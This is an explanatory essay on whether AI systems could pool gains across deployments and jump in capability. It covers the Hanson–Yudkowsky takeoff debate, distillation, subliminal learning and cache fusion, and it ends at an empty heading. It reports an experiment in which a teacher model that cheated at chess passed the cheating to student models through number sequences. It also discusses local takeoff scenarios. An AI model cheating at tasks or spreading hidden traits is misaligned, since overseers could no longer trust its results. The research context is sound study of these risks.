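# Whether AI systems could combine what they learn across deployments and jump in capability

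## What the claim says, step by step

Companies now run many copies and versions of AI systems at the same time. Some copies write software, others answer customers or help with research, and any of these settings can produce an improvement that the others lack. Some writers on AI expect developers, or the systems themselves, to gather these improvements, combine them and use the result to build better AI, making capability rise faster than people anticipate. The argument goes back at least to a 2008 dispute over whether AI systems could trade what they know. It is a series of separate claims about software, and the earlier claims can be true even if a later one is false.

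### Models, copies and agents

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, the program predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further on narrower material, such as examples of following instructions or tasks with a checkable answer. After that, the weights normally stop changing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, describes the current way of building models as one that ends with frozen weights.

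A finished model is a file that its developer can load onto ten thousand computers to get ten thousand copies that start out identical. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can do the same. A deployment is one setting in which a model works, such as a product, a company or a running agent. Copies in different deployments meet different documents and make different mistakes, but frozen weights retain none of it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how builders place memory and skills outside the weights, notes that a single set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and needs, and finds no mechanism in the weights for telling those users apart.

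An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent plans towards goals, works with little or no human oversight, and may, for example, create files or delegate tasks to other agents. The code around the model makes this possible. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, calls this code the scaffold and lists its parts: the fixed instructions that precede every call to the model, the routines that carry out the model's requests to open a file or run a program, the routine that extracts a final answer, and any supporting infrastructure.

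An improvement can be in a model's weights or outside them. An engineer may retrain the model, or leave it alone and write a better scaffold or fuller notes for it to read. Because notes and code are text, a quite different model can often use them, but a change to the weights usually works only in the model it came from.

### Why software can share what it learns

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) described thousands of identical digital agents that each study a different dataset and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. He contrasted them with people, who cannot copy the changes in their brains to someone else and so have to teach a trade by explaining, demonstrating and correcting, often for years. In his view, pooling explains why chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

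The arithmetic is simple. Let N copies start from the same weights, *w*. Copy number *i* works through its own data and computes a change, Δᵢ. Every copy then adopts the same new weights:

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Each copy has now learned something from all N datasets, although it processed only one. This sharing works only if a given weight plays the same role in every copy. In two models from unrelated training runs, it generally does not, and averaging their weights usually produces a useless model. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit this kind of sharing to instances that are alike.

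Hinton's point is also mainly about training. Developers already spread a training run over many machines and combine the results, which helps explain how much knowledge a model has at release. This does not show that copies deployed in a bank and a hospital learn from each other afterwards.

AI systems that differ from each other can still exchange records of what they did, which software can store, copy perfectly and replay for training. But Genewein and colleagues caution that watching another agent's actions may not be enough to learn how to decide. For example, if a log shows that a trader sold at noon but omits the phone call that made her sell, a system that learns from it to sell at noon has learned the wrong rule.

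Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has sketched a far more ambitious kind of sharing. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a central AI repeatedly sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. The essay is about future systems that can do almost anything a person can. Patel labelled it speculation and gave it a 25% chance of roughly describing how such firms will work.

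### The five premises

To get from shareable software to surprisingly fast progress, the argument needs the following:

1. Useful gains arise in separate places.
2. People or AI systems can move those gains from one system to another.
3. The gains combine without cancelling one another.
4. The combined gains cross a threshold, or they speed up further gains.
5. All of this happens faster than forecasters and evaluators expect.

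The first premise requires the places where AI systems are deployed to differ. A thousand copies that all fail at the same problem can't help one another solve it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, see scaffolds as a source of difference, because builders put knowledge of one field into them and prescribe a way of reasoning that suits it, sometimes at the cost of other tasks, so that agents become specialists in practice. But Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's groups of agents as often superficial, a matter of giving the same generalist model different prompts, and attribute many of the efficiency gains to agents working in parallel. Running more copies in parallel gets more work done but need not create any new skill to pass on.

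The second premise could be met in several ways. A developer can train one model on another's outputs (distillation) or build a single model from the weights of several (merging). Agents can also pass on records of what they tried and what worked, without changing any weights (experience sharing). None of these techniques removes the commercial obstacle to sharing between firms. Patel expects in the essay that once a firm can copy its workers at will, its remaining advantage will lie in industry-specific knowledge and data. If that is right, firms have good reason to keep the most useful gains to themselves, which makes pooling inside one company much more plausible than pooling across the industry.

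The third premise fails to the extent that a model loses existing abilities when a developer adds new ones, a problem called interference. For example, a model that gains 20 skills but loses 15 has improved little overall.

The fourth premise combines two different mechanisms, thresholds and feedback. Thresholds matter when a job has many steps and a single failure spoils it. An agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such jobs. At 95% per step it finishes about 60%, so a modest improvement on each step turns a mostly useless agent into a fairly useful one. Feedback works over time, as better AI speeds up the research, programming or data production that makes the next AI better.

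Premise five concerns forecasters and evaluators. AI trend lines already include the effects of any pooling that happened while the trend formed, so a forecaster who extends the line automatically accounts for that much. Pooling would push capability above the forecast only if it became more common or worked better. Evaluators who test one system at a time could miss ability that is spread over a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry that general ability of this kind might not be recognised at once, since no single agent would show it.

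One can accept most of these steps and go no further. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) expected that models which keep learning on the job would combine what all their copies learn. He thought one of these models might quite rapidly become, in effect, a superintelligence, even without further progress in algorithms. He also thought that such learning was years away, and that people would get plenty of warning because competition pushes companies to release a broken early version first.

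Which premises must hold, and how fully, depends on the conclusion. The weak conclusion, that progress is steadily faster than it would be without pooling, does not require premise five, and the first three premises can hold imperfectly. If a combined system keeps three quarters of what each source contributed, for example, it may still be well ahead of any one of them. For the rate of progress to keep rising, the feedback half of premise four must also hold.

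The strong conclusion is a sudden jump in capability, which requires more than larger gains. If improvements trickle into a common pool every week, capability grows faster but doesn't jump. A jump requires many gains to take effect at nearly the same time, for example because a new method suddenly makes them transferable, or because the last missing skill completes a chain of tasks. Very quick feedback might also cause one. Tomašev and colleagues allow that skills may slowly accumulate across a network, or that someone may introduce a smarter orchestration framework (software that assigns tasks to agents and picks their tools) and abruptly raise the whole network's ability. Whether a jump comes as a surprise depends on premise five.

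### Coverage, transfer, synergy and feedback

If two agents, A and B, each solve 60 tasks on a 100-task test, and 40 of those tasks are the same, then together they solve 60 + 60 − 40 = 80 tasks. Their coverage, the share of tasks that at least one member of a group can solve, is 80%.

Coverage doesn't help a user who can't tell which agent to ask. A user who flips a coin for each task will complete the 40 tasks both agents can do and, on average, half of the 40 that only one can do. That makes 60, the same as using A alone. Getting from 60 to 80 requires a good way to send each task to the right agent, or to recognise the right answer when the two disagree.

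Transfer means that one system gains an ability another already had. If a developer copies B's skills into A perfectly, A rises from 60 to 80. Copying from B can't raise A's score further, because B has no other skills that would help on this test, and interference would leave A below 80.

Now suppose that the pair also solves 10 of the 20 tasks that neither agent can solve alone. Those 10 are synergy, and they bring the pair's total to 90. A fair test would first give each agent as much time and computing power as the pair used, since a single agent with twice the resources may solve some of the 10 by itself.

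| Situation | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user picks an agent at random | 60 | 60 | 60 on average |
| Every task goes to the right agent | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| A gains all of B's skills | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| The pair also solves 10 new tasks | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Whether a group shows synergy depends on how much work is treated as one task. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report that one agent coordinates while a second searches for news and filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. If the task is the whole report, no agent can do it alone, so the group shows synergy. Scoring the searching, extracting and analysing separately would show only coverage. The same applies to a single model. If A acquires B's skills and can then solve new problems that require both sets at once, those extra problems count as synergy.

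The table leaves out feedback. Suppose the pair, with its 90 tasks, helps engineers finish the next model in eight months instead of twelve. The pair's current score stays at 90, but the next model and everything after it come sooner.

The table also shows the difference between a jump in one system and a jump in what all systems can do together. When A gains B's skills, A can solve 20 more tasks, but B could already solve all of them. When a good router, a program that sends each task to the right agent, replaces the coin, the pair's result rises from 60 to 80 even though neither agent has changed. An evaluator who tests only A would miss this second jump.

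### What counts as a jump

A jump is a gain that would have taken much longer at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made this measurable:

size of the jump = (gain ÷ earlier rate) − time that actually passed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of abrupt advances in technology, measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump robust when the new point clearly departs from the past trend.

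Those bands suit ships and bridges better than AI, because two years is a long time in AI. If agents had been gaining 10 tasks a year on the test above, and transfer took A from 60 to 80 in three months, that would be two years of progress in a quarter of a year, a jump of 1.75 years.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the assumed earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treats past progress as either linear or exponential. If a measure goes from 100 to 200 to 400 in successive years and then reaches 1,600 a year later, the last step equals two years of progress on a trend of yearly doubling, so the jump is one year. On a straight line at the average past rate of 150 a year, the same step equals eight years of progress, so the jump is seven years. A reported jump in AI capability is therefore incomplete without the trend it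 was measured against.

Fast progress can also be smooth. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI that can produce 50% economic growth to come before AI that can produce 100%, probably by some years. That would be a drastic change without a sudden jump in capability, which is close to what the weak conclusion predicts.

AI Impacts addresses the strong version of the claim in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It reports that none of the arguments it had seen convinced it that a large jump in AI is more likely than the very low base rate for technology in general, though it regards the question as open. The group defines a large jump as a century of progress or more. A jump of two or three years would be far smaller, but could still leave evaluators with tests built for much weaker systems.

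## The 2008 dispute over whether AI systems could trade what they know

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated sudden jumps in AI capability in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts along with later material. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to start improving itself at some point and far surpass everything else within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". Hanson also expected machine intelligence to bring very fast growth, but spread across a whole economy of people, firms and machines.

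The first outcome is a local takeoff, and the second is a collective takeoff. Which is more likely depends partly on whether one AI system can use what another has learned.

### Yudkowsky's case that improvements stay put

On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson had in mind, warning that he might have got it wrong. In that future, many specialised AIs each master a field, although none is more competent overall than a person, and they trade knowledge and even skills. Together with their owners and the surrounding economy, they improve much faster than any of them could alone. This is an early version of the claim that AI systems will pool their gains and speed up, and Yudkowsky argued that it would not happen.

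He doubted that such specialists could exist. A job like biological research draws on many parts of the mind at once, so he thought an AI that could do it could also learn many other jobs. He compared a human-level AI with a single skill to a global economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. If all capable systems are generalists, they have little need to get skills from each other.

Yudkowsky's main objection concerned what he called cognitive content, meaning what a system has learned, as opposed to the data it learned from. A chess programmer in 2008 could download recorded games, but she had no way to add what another program had learned from them to her own program. Yudkowsky observed that researchers reused the data but had each new program learn from it from scratch. Cheaper computing would strengthen this habit by making relearning less expensive.

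AI systems at the time had very different architectures, the basic designs that determine how a system stores and uses what it learns. Yudkowsky thought that trading knowledge would be hard even between two AIs running the same code. If both come across an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, and soon the two are in effect thinking in different languages. Since both have seen the same apple, they can match up their concepts of it and start a common vocabulary. But they would need a special language to share the rest, and he suspected that as AIs became more sophisticated, sharing would get harder for quite a while before it got easier.

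Neural networks from unrelated training runs have much the same problem, so averaging their weights usually fails. Hinton's identical copies avoid it. In 2008, Yudkowsky allowed a similar exception for AIs of the same lineage whose designers built them to trade what they know.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in code. An AI can install a better routine in itself immediately, but an AI with different code would have to rework the routine first. General algorithms are easier to share, though few were widely used by 2008. An AI that could understand and adapt them would already be able to do AI research, and Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff to begin before there were many such AIs. If improvements can't spread, the further improvements they make possible can't spread either, so the leader's advantage compounds.

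### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered on 6 December in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He pointed out that new technologies usually appear in many forms and then converge. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, popular designs become standards, and those who stick with odd ones tend to become marginal. He therefore attributed the clashing architectures to the visionaries who proposed them, and noted that commercial software developers try much harder to be compatible.

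Hanson thought standards mattered because an AI would need a vast amount of content as well as a good design. This content included facts, such as the capital of France, and anything that helps a system direct its attention well, such as expectations about which patterns in the data matter. He argued that groups that share enough standards to build up this content together would usually beat loners who start from scratch. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data or data that its parents have processed. Hanson replied that babies get raw data, but that their genes guide what they look for, and their parents direct their attention and tell them a lot.

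Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, and he foresaw much of modern computing. Yet the team never got far ahead of others, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead blamed weak feedback, arguing that Engelbart's tools could help his engineers work, whereas an AI might redesign itself.

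On 16 November, Hanson had already listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to widen if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It tends to narrow if competitors need supplies from each other, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Information leaks narrow it by letting laggards copy the leader, and shared standards help them understand and use what has leaked. Legal barriers to sharing can keep it wide. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced smaller gaps than the origin of life mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

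Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own improvement. The two men therefore agreed that leaks and standards hold back a runaway leader. They disagreed about how common leaks and standards would be in AI, and about whether feedback inside one system would be strong enough to outweigh them.

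### Narrower gaps and faster progress

In 2008 easy sharing was an argument against one system racing ahead. People now also use it as an argument for fast progress by AI as a whole, and Patel expects a model that combines what all its copies learn to improve very quickly. A small model shows how both can be right. Suppose that project A makes 3 units of progress a month by its own efforts and project B makes 2, and that each can also use a share *s* of the other's gains:

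A's monthly progress = 3 + 2*s*

B's monthly progress = 2 + 3*s*

The gap between the two projects grows by 1 − *s* units a month, and together they advance by 5 + 5*s* units a month. With no sharing (*s* = 0), A pulls one unit further ahead every month. With complete sharing (*s* = 1), the gap stops growing and each project advances by 5 units a month, which is faster than A advances without sharing.

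The model assumes that A and B discover different things. If B discovers only what A already knows, sharing helps B catch up but gives A nothing. The model also leaves out incentives, since a firm has less reason to pay for discoveries that reach its rivals at once.

Hanson held both views from the start. On 4 December 2008, he noted in a post that growth in human history had accelerated mainly in three sudden jumps, and said he would look for more such jumps in the future. He expected them to be worldwide unless information faced much higher barriers than it had with farming and industry. A jump in the rate of growth need not involve a sudden jump in capability.

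Yudkowsky did not find the collective version reassuring. He argued that even if AIs traded skills freely, human brains could adopt none of the improvements, so people would be like a country that can't use any new technology. He also thought that once AI did the research, progress would keep accelerating rather than settle into steady exponential growth with a shorter doubling time.

### Two kinds of intelligence explosion

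Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the question by asking why the most advanced country doesn't get further and further ahead, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had worked out. Our hominid ancestors, by contrast, kept getting further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never spread to the chimpanzees.

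He then sketched two extremes:

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Too different for AIs to trade what they learn | Similar enough for AIs to trade learned content and code |
| Research | Leading projects keep most of it secret | Projects sell or publish nearly all of it |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own changes to itself | Other AIs and published research |
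| Leads | A few days can become decisive | Small, and laggards catch up |

Yudkowsky pointed out that these features need not occur together. For example, firms could all use the same architecture and still keep their best methods secret.

Yudkowsky also thought that large enough returns on self-improvement would favour a single winner almost regardless of everything else. In the global extreme, an inventor earns more by selling an improvement than by keeping it, just as a novelist does better by selling a book to thousands of readers. But if someone found a trick that produced superintelligence five seconds later, a rival would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, and the owner would have no reason to sell it. Yudkowsky used this example to illustrate his point, though he called it too extreme to be plausible.

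The same point holds at less extreme speeds. If capability doubles every *D* days and a rival is *L* days behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a one-week lag, the leader is about 1.3% ahead if capability doubles once a year, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every day. Pooling that speeds everyone up can therefore reopen the gaps it closed, unless information also travels faster.

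By 2013 Yudkowsky had partly conceded the argument about sharing. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their programmers shared algorithms. This and Hanson's argument about standards had moved him significantly towards thinking that the distributed outcome was "not completely unthinkable". He still leaned towards the local outcome, mostly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement.

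Yudkowsky had doubts about pooling between AIs of different designs, but he was never sceptical of pooling as such. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky remarked that a team of AIs could have copied the best players' skills to everyone, whereas the humans were limited to speech. That advantage supports pooling inside one project. In an update he acknowledged that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

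### Drexler's AI services

A collective takeoff would not require AIs to trade with one another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world in which AI provides many separate services, such as translation and image recognition, and some of those services help develop new AI. One program might search for better network designs while another tunes the settings for training, and developers then use the improved parts in the next round. AI technology as a whole keeps improving itself this way, although no single system does. Drexler argued that loosely connected work, like that of today's AI researchers, is enough to drive the process. His examples of automated research were narrow, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

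Drexler also explained why developers would pool the experience of many agents. If *N* agents do similar work and send their records to one place, the developer gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time and can spread the cost of training over all *N* agents. A thousand cars that each drive 50 miles a day collect as much data in a day as one car would in almost three years. The developer trains on the records, tests the new software and sends it to every car. Skill won't increase in proportion to the miles driven, though, because much driving is repetitive.

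This avoids the problem with the apple, because the cars send only data, which even Yudkowsky thought was easy to share. The developer does the learning once, so nobody has to translate one car's concepts for another. But a company that pools its own cars' data may also gain a growing lead over its rivals. If the firm with the most cars learns fastest, it can sell more cars and learn faster still. Hanson listed this kind of cumulative advantage as something that widens gaps. So pooling within a firm can favour a local takeoff, even though pooling between firms works against one.

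### Scoring the predictions

About 15 years after the debate began, the online retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with events. Its test was whether someone who believed Hanson would have been more or less surprised than someone who believed Yudkowsky. It scored the two predictions about sharing for Hanson.

The retrospective called Hanson the clear winner on whether AI systems can easily exchange cognitive content. Most of the field had settled on neural networks, mostly transformers. Engineers could adapt a language model to handle images, or reuse one model's internal representations for other tasks. They could also average the weights of two image generators that shared an architecture and training data, and get a sensible result. The retrospective acknowledged that people were making these exchanges, because AIs were not yet agent-like enough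 to do it themselves.

The other prediction was that improvements in one AI project would help others. The evidence here is more straightforward, because a better transformer is useful for speech, text and images, no matter who invents it.

One commenter on the retrospective would have expected the first verdict to go the other way. The commenter said developers can train one language model on another's outputs, but knew of no way to improve a model's internal representations by giving it access to another's. Another comment sided with Yudkowsky on this point because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything.

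The first commenter also thought that weight averaging worked only for image generators. It can also work for language models that share their starting weights and early training, but models that rival companies train from scratch generally don't share these.

The two sides are judging different claims. The retrospective counts any reuse of trained parts, even if engineers do all the work. The commenter counts only direct exchange between language models, which is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by the apple, and his view held up better on that narrower claim. But he had also concluded that improvements would stay inside the system that made them, and that prediction has held up poorly, because methods spread through papers and code even when learned concepts can't.

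Hanson's record on content is also mixed. He was right that AI would need a huge amount of human knowledge, but he saw promise in Cyc, a project to write facts about the world into a database by hand. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Developers have since got much further by training neural networks on a large fraction of everything people have written, and Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, according to the retrospective. It is still unknown whether one system could become far more capable than all the others, so a commenter suggested postponing judgment on most of the debate.

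Another possible reason language models rarely exchange knowledge is that companies train them on very similar text, so two models may have little to learn from each other. If models learned different things from different customers or training tasks, training one on another's outputs would become more valuable. The commenter accepted that such training was possible, and it doesn't require the two models to represent an apple in the same way.

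## Moving a capability from one model to another

In distillation, a developer has one model, the teacher, produce answers, and trains another model, the student, to give the same answers. This works even between models with quite different internals, because it needs only text that both can process, and the student builds its own internal version of whatever it learns.

### How distillation works

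A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. To distil a skill, a developer:

1. collects prompts that call for the skill,
2. runs the teacher on them and saves its answers, sometimes along with its probabilities,
3. runs the student over the same text and compares its probabilities with the teacher's,
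4. adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The loss is the number that this training tries to make small. Let *p*_T(*v*) be the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, given the prompt and the text so far, and let *p*_S(*v*) be the student's. At each position,

loss = −Σ_v *p*_T(*v*) log *p*_S(*v*)

To calculate the loss, we multiply the logarithm of the student's probability for each possible token by the teacher's probability, add up the results and flip the sign. The loss is high when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, while the student gives each 50%, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 if the student matches the teacher exactly, and it can't go lower because the teacher splits its probability between the two tokens.

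A developer who has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss, −log *p*_S(*y*), where *y* is the token the teacher wrote. Over many examples this trains the student toward the same probabilities, since the teacher writes "Paris" nine times out of ten. But a single "Paris" doesn't show that the teacher gave "Lyon" 10%, so the student needs more text to learn as much.

A student model trained on the teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher reached. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice rarely reaches. A student that makes an early mistake in a long calculation ends up in a situation the teacher's examples never covered, and its errors build up. The report also cites earlier research in which students picked up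 a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

### Letting the teacher grade the student

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each token. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, three recent Chinese model families, all use it. A common loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ_v *p*_S(*v*) log [*p*_S(*v*) / *p*_T(*v*)]

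This time the weights are the student's own probabilities, so the loss rises when the student favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab estimated it from the single token the student wrote, as log *p*_S(*y*) − log *p*_T(*y*). In the example above, the estimate is 1.61 if the student writes "Lyon" and −0.59 if it writes "Paris".

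The grades can show where a student model's reasoning went wrong. One student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began this line of reasoning and barely penalised the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from everything before it.

The lab then tested the method on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems for American school students. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion weights. It first trained on answers written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In the second stage, Qwen3-8B, the finished version of that base model, graded the student's attempts. The lab calculated the computation required as if the grader had 32 billion weights.

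| Training | Prompts | Computing operations, teacher and student | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 60% |
| Then on-policy distillation | 77,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 70% |
| Or more of the teacher's text | 1.6 million | 4.9 × 10²¹ | about 70% (projected) |

On-policy distillation used about a thirtieth of the compute needed for the alternative, training on text generated by the teacher, or a ninth if that text already existed. However, the lab never ran the alternative and projected its score from the earlier trend. The saving also applied only to the second stage of training, and the first stage used about seven times as much compute as the second.

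A second experiment is more relevant to pooling. The lab trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from whether the final answer is right. It then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model. Distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a strategy that works, and a teacher model can pass on the strategy without the student repeating the search. If one deployment does the search, other copies can therefore learn the skill with much less computing. However, the teacher and student in this experiment started from identical weights, which is close to the best case for distillation.

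On-policy distillation can also fail. It mostly strengthens things the student might already write, so a student that lacks the relevant facts writes nothing useful for the teacher to reinforce. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong et al., 2026) describes students that barely responded to a teacher even though their predictions differed greatly from the teacher's. Other students got worse, because changes that brought single tokens closer to the teacher also made bad continuations more likely, and the teacher's grades were unreliable on those continuations. Training a student on the teacher's text first can prepare it for on-policy distillation, even if this initial training hardly raises its score.

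### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer unintended traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. The student came to prefer the same animal, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with a filter that kept only three-digit numbers and separators. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "Purrfect!", although it had never seen the teacher's instruction about cats.

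Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost anything tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, so the student also picks up traits stored in those weights. Hinton's identical copies can average their weight changes for a similar reason.

The same effect can transfer a skill as well as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student model, which was a copy of the original model, trained on these answers and then counted letters correctly 59.8% of the time. In a weaker version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, and a control student trained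 on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

They also tried to transfer a skill the student could not have had, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The transfer worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. From text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the network. In a third test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess wrote number sequences, and students trained on them tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. A company that distils a useful skill may therefore spread bad behaviour too, even if it has removed every visible trace of that behaviour from the data.

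These effects are much weaker between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to Nemotron, which has a different base. Its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training could raise it to 80.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

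Other experiments have found a small amount of transfer between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats to train two students. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, it exceeded every control in 14% of runs, and the typical margin was 2.5 points.

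It isn't clear how reliable hidden transfer is, even between copies of one model. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed after training. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a model with 160 million of them. For pooling, it seems safest to assume that hidden transfer matters mainly among models with a common base, such as those of a single company. To move a skill to an unrelated model, a developer needs data that exercises the skill.

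### Exchanging internal states

Models can also exchange information without writing it out. As a language model reads, it computes numbers for each token and stores them in its KV-cache, a working memory that it uses while it writes. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) introduces a small network, called a fuser, that converts one model's cache into a form another model can use. Both models read the question, the fuser adds the first model's converted cache to the second model's cache, and the second model answers. Training changes only the fuser.

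The main receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and one of its sharers was Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaging the scores that the paper reports on four multiple-choice tests gives:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Sharer alone | 41.6% |
| Receiver after ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Sharer writes an analysis for the receiver | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
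| Receiver fused with the sharer | 48.0% |

The fused pair does better than either model alone and better than the two models communicating by text. It is also faster than text, taking about 0.45 seconds per question on one test instead of 1.6, because the sharer doesn't have to write anything. But the receiver still gains 9.4 of the 11 points when it is paired with a copy of itself. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra training and the second pass over the question, and perhaps 1.5 points from the other model's knowledge.

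One check for this, from *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), is to give the receiver a cache from a different question. Any gain that remains after the swap can't come from information about the question at hand.

The experiments also provide some evidence about whether different models form similar representations. Fu and colleagues compared the caches of two Qwen3 models, one several times larger than the other, and found them far apart. A small trained network could move the larger model's cache into the range the smaller one normally uses, although the converted cache filled only part of that range. This is modest evidence of similarity, since the two models come from one family and a flexible converter can learn to bridge large differences. Fusion also worked with Llama and Gemma models as sharers, which suggests that models from different companies organise information in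 related but not interchangeable ways.

Models in the same family may match more closely. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixed the caches of different-sized Qwen3 models by interpolation, with no trained converter, and the result could beat both models. The method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the experiments used models that split text into tokens the same way.

A fuser is roughly the special language that Yudkowsky thought two AIs would need, but each fuser serves only one pair. Ten models would need 90 fusers to all share with one another in both directions. Fu and colleagues regard connecting many models as an open problem if the amount of training is to grow only in proportion to the number of models. They also found that a much weaker sharer can mislead a stronger receiver. The receiver's weights don't change, so it keeps nothing and returns to 37% when the sharer is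 removed.

### Copying between companies

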